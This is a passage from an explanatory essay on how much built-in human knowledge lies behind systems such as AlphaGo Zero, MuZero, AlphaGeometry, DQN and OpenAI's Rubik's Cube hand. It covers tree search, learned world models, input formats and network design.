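The designers also used their knowledge of chess to choose the network's input. AlphaZero's network received the last eight positions, but MuZero's received the last 100 in chess so that it could predict draws correctly. A chess game can be drawn after each side makes 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and designers who didn't know this rule would have had little reason to choose 100.

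According to the paper's abstract, MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". This is a fair description of the search beyond the current position, but not of the whole system. Later descriptions often repeat the broader claim. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes MuZero as suited to domains "where the underlying rules are unknown". That is correct if it means unknown to the program, but a game engine or the physical world must still apply the rules while the program collects experience.

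### What MuZero achieved

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation for each position in the search. With up to ten seconds per move in Go, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training, MuZero's learned model still worked as well in search as AlphaZero's perfect simulator.

The other test was a standard set of 57 Atari video games, on which programs that plan with a learned model had done badly. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%. The previous best program, R2D2, which does not plan ahead, scored 1,921%. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games and used 20 billion frames of play, compared with R2D2's 37.5 billion. A second version of MuZero, designed to learn from less play, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames. The best earlier program in that comparison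 reached 431%.

MuZero failed completely at some games, which the averages don't show. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points come only after a long series of correct actions, it scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753. Planning also helped less than in Go. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move and fell slightly beyond that, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model.

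These results show that a program can plan well in Go without an engine in its search, provided it can play millions of games with one. The Atari results extend this to games whose rules the designers never wrote out for the program. For those games, the original game software, running on an emulator, served as the engine.

### How accurate the learned model is

A learned model can go wrong in a way that an engine can't, because it applies each prediction to the result of the last one. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) sets out the conditions under which this becomes serious. Suppose the model's error in a single step is never more than ε, and that a step multiplies any existing error by at most L. The error e after each further step then satisfies:

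eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

If ε is 0.01 and L is 0.5, old errors shrink at each step and the total never exceeds 0.02. If L is 1.5, the total can reach about 0.13 after five steps and over 66 after twenty. These are worst cases, and the real error may be much smaller, but they show why a model that is nearly perfect one step ahead can be useless twenty steps ahead.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured such errors in MuZero. The researchers trained 80 copies on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game *Breakout*. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the real task gave. Predictions were very good for one or two steps and got steadily worse after that. They were also worse for actions that MuZero was unlikely to take. This is a problem for planning, which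 is partly meant to discover when an unlikely action is better.

He and colleagues also tested the learned model without the network's guidance. They replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model and made the search treat all actions as equally promising. This search found good actions when it used the true simulator. With the learned model, it worked to some extent on the cart task and failed completely on the other two. Normally, the network's action probabilities make this weakness less visible by keeping the search close to actions whose results the model predicts well. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps less by improving planning than by giving the network a richer way to represent values and actions.

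Their study included no board games, where MuZero's planning had looked strongest. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied two board games and three Atari games. The board games were Go on a small 9 × 9 board and Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The researchers trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures, so they could see what the model predicted.

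In the board games, the pictures were accurate for the first few moves and blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, and the ball in *Breakout* was missing even from pictures of the current screen. In Gomoku, the search included impossible positions, including some where a player had put a stone on an occupied point and one where White completed five in a row after Black had already won. This did little harm, because the model's estimate of who was winning stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

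Guei and colleagues also found a reason an inaccurate model can support good play. The search averages many estimates, and in Go some were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. More simulations improved play in both board games. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. The networks were much smaller than DeepMind's, so the details may not apply to the larger ones, but the contrast between Go and Atari matches what Schrittwieser and colleagues saw.

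The two studies suggest that MuZero learned a working substitute for the game engine in situations similar to those in its own games, whereas a real engine works equally well for moves nobody has tried. They also suggest that MuZero learned this substitute more successfully for board games than for video games.

### Learned simulators in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often call a learned substitute for an environment a world model. Many systems still train their world models inside hand-written simulators, so researchers can check the model against the simulator. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) did this for three systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up and balance a pole on a cart, and move a jointed arm to a target. All the training data came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator programmed by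 people.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their world models made poor predictions only a few steps ahead. The predictions were worst when the systems learned from images, which do not show speeds directly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned from rewards, then planned with its world model alone. Versions with accurate models did as well as before, but the image-based versions did much worse on the pendulum and cart tasks. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system has learned an accurate model of its simulator. These tasks are also far simpler than anything a household robot would face.

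Other learned simulators learn from video. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a model that turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that users can explore and change in real time. It opened to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan in November, according to Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). The line of research began in 2024 with a model that, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), learned from unlabelled video, without a game engine or a record of people's actions.

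A learned simulator needs no hand-written rules, but it learns how things move from recordings that people made. If the recordings show video games, hand-written game engines computed every frame that the model learned to imitate.

Such a model could do some of the engine's work, since it computes what happens next and lets a user start again from the same prompt. But it can generate a convincing picture of a kitchen without determining whether a robot in it has cleaned the dishes properly. To train an agent in that kitchen as DeepMind trained MuZero, someone would still have to choose the goal and supply a reliable way to score each attempt.

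## Search procedures and symbolic solvers

A rules engine can compute the position that follows from any move, but not which moves are worth examining. In AlphaGo Zero, Monte Carlo tree search selected those moves. In some other systems known for what they learned, hand-written code even works out part of the answer.

### How the tree search works

The search builds a tree of positions joined by moves. For each move it stores four numbers: N, how often the search has tried the move; W, the total of the value estimates that followed; Q, their average, W/N; and P, the network's move probability. Each simulation goes through the first three steps below, and after 1,600 simulations the program takes the fourth.

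1. Select. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus explained below. It does the same in the next position, and so on, until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
2. Expand and evaluate. The network evaluates the new position once. Its move probabilities become the P values of the moves available there, and their N, W and Q start at zero.
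3. Back up. The program goes back along the path it took. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to N, adds the network's value estimate to W (from the point of view of the player making that move) and recalculates Q.
4. Play. The program chooses a real move according to the visit counts. It keeps the part of the tree below that move for its next turn and throws the rest away.

The bonus is:

U = c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

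Here ΣN is the number of visits to all moves from the position, and c is a constant. A move gets a large bonus if the network rates it highly and the search has rarely tried it. The bonus shrinks as N grows, so in the long run the search chooses moves by their average result, Q.

In the earlier example, the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 5%. The table compares the two moves at an early and a later point in the search, with c set to 1. The remaining visits went to other moves.

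| Visits so far (ΣN) | Move | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | A | 9 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 16 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | A | 39 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 100 | B | 24 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

After 16 visits, the search tries A again. By 100 visits, A has tended to turn out badly and B well, so the search selects B, although the network had given A eight times the probability of B.

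The value of c matters. If it had been 3, the early totals would have been 0.58 for A and 0.60 for B, and the search would have turned to B at once. Silver and colleagues tuned such settings on the network from their preliminary run using Gaussian process optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials and uses it to pick the next settings to try. A network that had already learned Go therefore helped to adjust the search for one that would start from random weights. This probably made little difference, since AlphaZero later succeeded at chess and shogi with almost the same settings.

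### What search adds to playing strength

To measure the contribution of search, Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament both with and without it. The full program, after 40 days of training and with five seconds per move, rated 5,185 Elo. The network alone, which played the move with the highest probability, rated 3,055. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the weaker player wins about one game in 200,000, though this is an extrapolation because nobody played that many games.

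AlphaGo Master, which used human games, had an Elo rating of 4,858, only 327 points below AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero dropped human games, as the title of DeepMind's paper advertised, but kept search, which made far more difference to the program's strength.

Still, the network alone was a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten Fan Hui in 2015, used tree search and 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144. The network's rating was only 89 points lower. With that gap, it would be expected to score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan without looking ahead at all.

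But the network had learned that skill from search, because it was trained on the search's move probabilities and on the results of games played using search. The 2,130 points measure how much search during a match adds to a network already trained on searches from millions of games. They don't show how strong the network would have become if it had been trained without search, and the *Nature* paper reports no such training run.

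The results of two older programs suggest that search may have contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. NeuroGo and RLGO learned Go from self-play by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the evaluation of each position towards the evaluations of later ones instead of towards search results. Silver and colleagues describe both as weak amateurs, although NeuroGo's designers had built knowledge of territory and connections into its network. Both programs also used much simpler learning systems than AlphaGo Zero, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in strength was due to search.

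### Chess networks that play without search

A better test would be a network that plays very well without search and never learned from search either. Several chess networks meet the first condition. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 270 million weights. It predicts the player's chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the best prediction. On the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs.

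The labels used to train the transformer came from Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second to evaluate each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. Stockfish 16 has an evaluation network that learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which used human chess heuristics. Some of the transformer's chess knowledge therefore comes indirectly from rules that people wrote.

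The program also used Stockfish during play. When several moves all led to an easy win, the transformer sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. If its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked highest.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Both played in three ways, choosing moves from the network's move probabilities, from its value estimates, or with a tree search of 400 simulations.

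| Program | Move probabilities only | Value estimates only | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added between 440 and 693 points, depending on the program and on which version without search it is compared with. The gain was much larger in AlphaGo Zero's tournament, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the game, the opponents and the amount of search were different. The middle column includes a little look-ahead, because a program that uses only value estimates has to generate and compare the positions that each legal move leads to.

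The transformer scored 2,299 in the same tournament, about the same as Leela playing from move probabilities. Leela had learned from its own searches instead of Stockfish's labels. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) rates BT4, a newer Leela network, at grandmaster level without search, and describes the Leela family as products of self-play with tree search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) presents another chess network that plays without search, trained on labels from Stockfish 17.

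All these networks learned from a search, either Stockfish's or their own. The only model in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison that didn't was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that had learned by predicting text. It had a rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with the transformer's 95.4%. It wasn't built for chess, so the gap is weak evidence of what a dedicated network could learn without search.

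The chess results show that a network can absorb much of what a search finds and then play without searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper on Leela's networks, describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as "distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer model". The transformer finished about 410 points below the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. Ruoss and colleagues point out that this kind of training needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source.

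### AlphaGeometry and its hand-written rivals

A tree search still depends on a network to judge positions, but in AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems in plane geometry, hand-written code carries out all the deductions. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average for gold medallists.

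The system combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to the facts given in the problem until it proves the goal or nothing new follows. It also turns statements about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them to find further equalities. If this doesn't prove the goal, the language model adds an auxiliary point, which is one that the problem doesn't mention, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, which divides the triangle into two matching halves.

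The engine also produced the training data. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, had the engine deduce what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Any proof that used a point its conclusion didn't mention became an example of an auxiliary construction. This gave 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs included such points. The language model started from random weights and learned only from these examples.

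The title's phrase "without human demonstrations" is accurate, because no human proofs went into the training. But people wrote the rules of deduction, and the engine that applied them could solve 14 of the 30 problems without a language model. When the researchers added hand-written rules for choosing auxiliary points, the engine solved 18.

Two other groups later investigated how far hand-written methods could go. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) returned to Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points and then checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept AlphaGeometry's general approach but replaced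 the language model, first with random choices of auxiliary points and then with heuristics that favour points with some special property, such as lying where at least three lines or circles meet.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
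| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method | 10 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, tested again | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Symbolic engine and Wu's method | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Faster symbolic engine alone | 15 | Duan and colleagues |
| Faster engine with random points | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| Faster engine with heuristics | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

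Wu's method did much better when Sinha and colleagues ran it than when Trinh and colleagues did, although Trinh and colleagues had allowed it up to 48 hours per problem. On a laptop, it solved 15 of the 30 problems, 14 of them within five seconds each. Sinha and colleagues could not translate four of the 30 into the software. An old method's score evidently depends a good deal on how much work someone puts into running it, which is a reason for caution when a new system beats an old one by a wide margin.

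The random points are a more serious challenge to the idea that learning was essential. The language model raised the score of AlphaGeometry's engine from 14 to 25. Duan and colleagues made their engine about 20 times as fast, and random guessing, with up to 4,096 sets of extra points on each problem, raised its score from 15 to 25. They also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, an unproved assumption that three points lie on a line, so they give AlphaGeometry's score as 24.

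They then compared the methods on 409 olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and the heuristics 64%. But to stay within the time limit on one machine, they limited AlphaGeometry to keeping 16 candidate constructions at a time, compared with 512 in the original tests. Trinh and colleagues had found that a cut from 512 to 8 lowered its score on the 30 problems from 25 to 21, so the limit may well have lowered its score here too. AlphaGeometry also used its own slower engine.

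No test has yet compared the language model with random guessing on the same engine and with the same computing budget. The closest is the original comparison, in which the language model solved 25 problems and hand-written rules solved 18 on the same engine. Duan and colleagues object that those rules were too rigid to be a good test. The language model probably did learn something useful about where to put extra points, but a faster engine could make up for not having it, at least on AlphaGeometry's 30 benchmark problems.

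DeepMind's next version also combined a language model with a symbolic engine. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the system solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. The symbolic engine was also faster, so the improvement can't be attributed to the language model alone.

AI systems no longer need a hand-written solver for Olympiad mathematics. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), earlier systems relied heavily on symbolic tools, such as geometry engines or the proof checker Lean, to produce training data and guide the search for proofs. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level by writing proofs in ordinary language. But both were language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they avoided symbolic tools by reintroducing human demonstrations.

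### The Rubik's Cube hand

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand turning a scrambled Rubik's Cube until each side was a single colour. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) begins by stating that the company had "trained a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube". The networks learned to control the hand and to judge the cube's position from camera images. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which sides to turn and in what order.

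*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the project's technical paper, explains how the solver and the control network work together. The solver produces a list of subgoals, each of which is either to turn a face of the cube by 90 degrees or to flip the cube so that another face is on top. The designers had noticed that the hand could turn the top face much more easily than the others, so they had it flip the cube first and then turn the top face. The control network learned to carry out these subgoals in a simulator that kept varying conditions such as friction and the size of the cube.

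Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its Rubik's cube robot hand. Wiltz (2019) reports in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* that his main complaint was that the system used an existing algorithm to solve the cube rather than learning how to solve it. He also objected that the cube contained sensors, that the hand succeeded with only 20% of the hardest scrambles, and that the project had not shown that the skill would transfer to other objects. Marcus called the work impressive but suggested a different title, "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". In an essay reprinted in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, he described the cube-solving algorithm as "innate, not learned".

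OpenAI's announcement did name Kociemba's algorithm, and a footnote explained that the company used it so that it could work on perception and handling objects, which were still difficult for machines. The paper likewise states that the key problem was sensing and control, since existing software easily finds the solution. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, dismissed the complaints as "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*. Wojciech Zaremba, the head of robotics, replied that the hand had also worked with a cube without sensors, though less well, and denied Marcus's claim that it had never succeeded with a fully scrambled cube.

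Both sides had a point. Liang and Kurenkov note in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that the paper and the announcement both made clear that the project wasn't about finding the solution. But many readers would take "trained to solve the Rubik's Cube" to mean that the networks had learned the puzzle. The Washington Post wrote as though they had, and later published a correction saying that the research focused on physical manipulation and "not on solving the puzzle".

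Using Kociemba's algorithm doesn't weaken the result OpenAI was after, though. The robot hand succeeded 60% of the time when the solution took 15 turns, and 20% of the time when it took 26. An attempt failed if the hand dropped the cube or ran out of time, and the algorithm could prevent neither. The success rates therefore test the learned control of the hand, although the headline suggested a different test. AlphaGeometry is harder to judge, because its score out of 30 is for the language model and the symbolic engine combined.

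### Is search knowledge of the game?

One defense of the claim that AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge of Go is that tree search is a general method. The formula for U contains nothing about stones or territory, and AlphaZero used the same search for three games. Silver and colleagues add that very similar algorithms have worked well in video games, robotics, industrial control and online recommendations. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton treats search as a model of the general methods that he thinks researchers should prefer to built-in human knowledge.

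This is a good reply to the claim that the search contained Go strategy, but a less convincing defence of "tabula rasa". Researchers originally introduced Monte Carlo tree search for Go, about a decade before AlphaGo Zero, and Marcus notes that virtually all Go programs had used it since. AlphaGo Zero's rule for selecting moves was almost identical to AlphaGo Fan's. AlphaGo Zero's designers therefore had about ten years of evidence that the method suits Go, and a team without that evidence might have spent a long time trying others. Marcus regards the program as a hybrid, a neural network embedded in the older style of AI in which programmers write explicit procedures for handling symbols.

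The search also relies on assumptions about the problem. Silver and colleagues write that their approach applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and neither player has hidden information. It needs a limited list of possible moves and a way to try them out without consequences, which can be a rules engine or a learned model like MuZero's. Many board games meet these conditions, so AlphaZero's results are good evidence for a general method of playing such games. The formula alone would be of little use in a negotiation or a medical treatment, which don't meet them.

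Symbolic solvers are much more specialised. Kociemba's algorithm solves only Rubik's Cubes. Trinh and colleagues argue that their framework could work in other areas of mathematics, and they list what someone would have to build first: code for the area's objects and definitions, a generator of random starting facts, a symbolic engine, and a procedure for tracing each conclusion back to the facts behind it. They acknowledge that building a powerful engine for a new area takes "deep domain expertise". The method for producing training data may be general, but experts would have to write down the rules of each new area before there was any data to train the language model on.

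## Input formats, action lists and network design

Designers can also supply knowledge through the way they describe a problem to a program. In one game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, using each number only once, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find it hard to follow. The numbers can be written in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal then adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the game is the same as noughts and crosses. The rules haven't changed and nobody has given any advice, but a player with the square no longer has to work out which numbers add up to 15.

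### Boards as grids of numbers

AlphaGo Zero's 17 input grids contain 6,137 ones and zeros in all. Besides the stones now on the board, they show the previous seven moves and whose turn it is. Silver and colleagues explain that the network needs the earlier moves to tell which moves are legal, because Go forbids some moves that would repeat an earlier position. It needs the current player's colour because White receives extra points for going second, so the same stones can mean a win for one colour and a loss for the other. Both items therefore reflect the designers' knowledge of the rules.

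For chess, AlphaZero's network receives 119 grids: 14 for each of the last eight positions, and seven for information such as castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The designers also laid out the network's output on the board. It has 73 possible moves from each square: 56 in straight or diagonal lines, eight knight's moves, and nine ways of promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen.

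In one experiment, Silver and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's output layout with a plain list of moves. Training was slightly slower, and the final result was almost identical. They add that training worked well with many reasonable formats. The original layout therefore saved some time in chess, but AlphaZero didn't need it.

### Convolution and symmetry

The grid format is useful mainly because the network's convolutional layers use it. For example, a layer might have a small pattern detector, called a filter, that covers a 3 × 3 patch and has these weights: 1 for an enemy stone in the centre, 1 for each of the player's own stones to the left, to the right and above, and −1 for an enemy stone below. The layer adds up the weights of the stones it finds. The total is 4 where a single enemy stone has only the point below it open, and at most 3 anywhere else. If the layer then subtracts 3 and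 turns negative numbers into 0, it produces a new grid with a 1 at each such stone, which the player could capture by playing just below it.

The layer uses the same weights at every point, which is called weight sharing and greatly reduces the number of weights needed. AlphaGo Zero's first layer has 256 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch of all 17 grids, for a total of 39,168 weights. A layer of the same size with a separate weight for every pairing of an input number with an output number would need about 567 million. Later layers combine the patterns detected by earlier ones, and each layer allows a stone to affect outputs one point farther away in every direction. A stone at one edge can affect the output at the opposite edge after 18 layers, and the smaller AlphaGo Zero network has 39 layers.

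Convolution assumes that a point's neighbours matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions fit Go. The AlphaZero paper acknowledges that Go is "well suited" to the network, because captures depend on adjacent points and the rules are the same all over the board. It also mentions the board's symmetry, the simple moves and the absence of draws.

Marcus notes that convolution doesn't fit Go perfectly, because stones near an edge or another group can behave differently. He would still be "astonished" if DeepMind could build a version of the system that learned as well in a similar time without convolution or an equivalent. The *Nature* paper doesn't test this, since every network it compares is convolutional.

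Chess and shogi fit the network less well. A pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still became stronger than Stockfish with the same kind of network, so a program that can play 44 million training games doesn't need a close fit between network and game.

Assuming that chess is symmetric would have taught the network false things about the game. Pawns only move forward, so turning a position upside down makes them head the wrong way, and castling works differently on the two sides of the board.

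AlphaZero used no built-in symmetry, even in Go, but it won 60 of 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, in a 2017 test by Silver and colleagues. AlphaZero had played 21 million training games, while AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million. The result shows that a Go program can do without built-in symmetry if it gets more practice, but not how much practice the symmetry had saved. Marcus adds that somebody had to know the games to decide where symmetry applied.

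### How much the network design contributed

AlphaGo Zero's network differed in two ways from that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. It was a residual network, in which a shortcut around each block of layers adds the block's input to its output. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Zero also used one network for both the move probabilities and the value estimate, while AlphaGo Lee used a separate network for each.

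To measure the effects of these differences, Silver and colleagues built four networks that covered every combination of the old and new features. They trained all four on the same 2 million games, taken from the end of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, and each played using AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds per move. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means an expected score of about 97%.

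The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. Silver and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to speed, since running one network takes less computation than running two. They think it mattered more that training the network on both tasks made it learn features of the position that are useful for both.

The residual networks had 39 layers in their main part and the older kind had 12, so the first 600 points reflect the combined effect of depth and shortcuts. The training games also came from a program that already had the new design, so the test doesn't show how well AlphaGo Lee's design would have learned from random weights and its own games.

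Even so, about 1,200 points is a large difference. In DeepMind's main tournament, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee but only 327 above AlphaGo Master, which shared its network design. These figures come from different tests and can't be subtracted from one another, but they suggest that much of the 100–0 victory over AlphaGo Lee came from a better network.

### What the Atari program received

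Marcus thought that DeepMind's Atari program, DQN (Deep Q-Network), came closer to a blank slate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) applied an early version to seven games "with no adjustment of the architecture or learning algorithm". When DeepMind published a stronger version two years later, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) asked in *From Pixels to Actions* how anyone could learn a game "totally from scratch" with only the pixels, the controls and the score.

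DQN estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. After every action, training moves the estimate towards this target:

target = r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for the best action available there. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. If the game has ended, no more rewards can follow, so the target is just r.

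The programs that learned Atari games in this way received more than pixels, controls and a score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, and later evaluation studies describe the usual additions:

- **Frame skipping.** The program chooses an action only once every four or five frames, and the system repeats it in between. This makes learning easier as well as faster, because fewer decisions separate an action from its result.
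- **Frame pooling.** Atari consoles sometimes drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow fading of old television screens to hide the flicker. The system merges successive frames so that objects don't vanish.
- **Frame stacking.** The network receives several recent frames together, because a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
- **Clipped rewards.** The system turns every gain in score into 1 and every loss into −1, so that the same training settings work for games with very different scores. The program then can't tell a small prize from a large one. In *Pac-Man*, eating a dot worth 10 points and a ghost worth 1,600 would count the same.
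- **Restricted action lists.** A joystick with eight directions and a fire button allows 18 combinations. For each game, many researchers gave their programs only the ones that had an effect.
- **Loss-of-life signals.** In games with several lives, DQN's designers ended each training episode when the program lost a life. During testing, it played on until the game was over.

The last item matters because it changes the target in the formula. Suppose the program loses a life and earns no reward, the network's best estimate for the next situation is 10, and γ is 0.99. If play continues, the target is 9.9, and the lost life barely affects it. If the episode ends, the target is 0, so the designers have in effect told the program that losing a life is as bad as losing the game.

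Machado and colleagues recommend ending training episodes only when the game ends, not when a life is lost, partly to minimize game-specific information. They also doubt that the loss-of-life signal is useful, citing earlier research in which it sometimes made play worse. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) notes that two of DQN's best-known successors, Rainbow and IQN, trained with the same signal. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a variant that marks each lost life in the training data without restarting the game, and concluded that scores with and without it are not comparable.

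*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* also follows Machado and colleagues in rejecting the restricted action lists. For some games, the list depended on the version of the Atari software, which made it hard for researchers to reproduce a result in *Breakout*.

The games also helped programs by being completely predictable. Each one started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results, so a program could get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses. To show this, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that records the sequences it has tried, mostly repeats the best one, and occasionally makes a random change. They then introduced "sticky actions", where at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table gives average scores towards the end of 50 million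 frames of training.

| Game | The Brute, predictable game | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, predictable game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five predictable games, but its scores fell sharply when the games became less predictable. DQN's scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that it had learned to respond to what was on the screen.

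Machado and colleagues also tested a much simpler learner that adds up weighted screen features, which researchers had designed for Atari games. With sticky actions, it scored 3,411 in *Asterix* and 31.8 in *Freeway*, slightly better than DQN, but only 1,851 in *Beam Rider*. They observe that neural networks replace the need for good handcrafted features with a need for an effective network design. People still have to design the network, but a design that suits dozens of games is less specific than a list of features for one game.

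Marcus's ranking therefore seems right as far as game knowledge goes. Most of DQN's interface was the same for every game, and it had no rules engine for planning. But its designers had adapted it to Atari games in general.

### Older programs that depended on their formats

Disputes about how much a format contributes are much older than AlphaGo Zero. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat created AM, a program that explored mathematics by itself. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM started with 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and incomplete descriptions of basic ideas about sets. Within an hour, it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers, as well as the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

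AM represented each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and created new concepts by making small changes to the code. For example, a Lisp program can check whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items and then doing the same for the rest. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a program that checks whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. A random change to an English sentence would rarely produce anything as useful.

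Lenat then tried to have the same kind of program discover new heuristics, with poor results. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* explains that Lisp has a deep relationship with mathematics but none with heuristics, so the changes that had produced good mathematical concepts almost always produced useless rules. For his next program, Eurisko, he designed a new language in which small changes to a heuristic would usually make sense. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* also emphasises the "crucial and unique role of representation" in forming theories. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) describes the lesson as a need for close coupling between the form of a representation and its meaning.

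This explanation came after the fact, and heuristics may be harder to discover than mathematical concepts for other reasons. The contrast is still informative because the method of making changes was much the same in both fields. AM's knowledge came visibly from its heuristics, but also from its programming language, a source that even Lenat did not fully appreciate at first.

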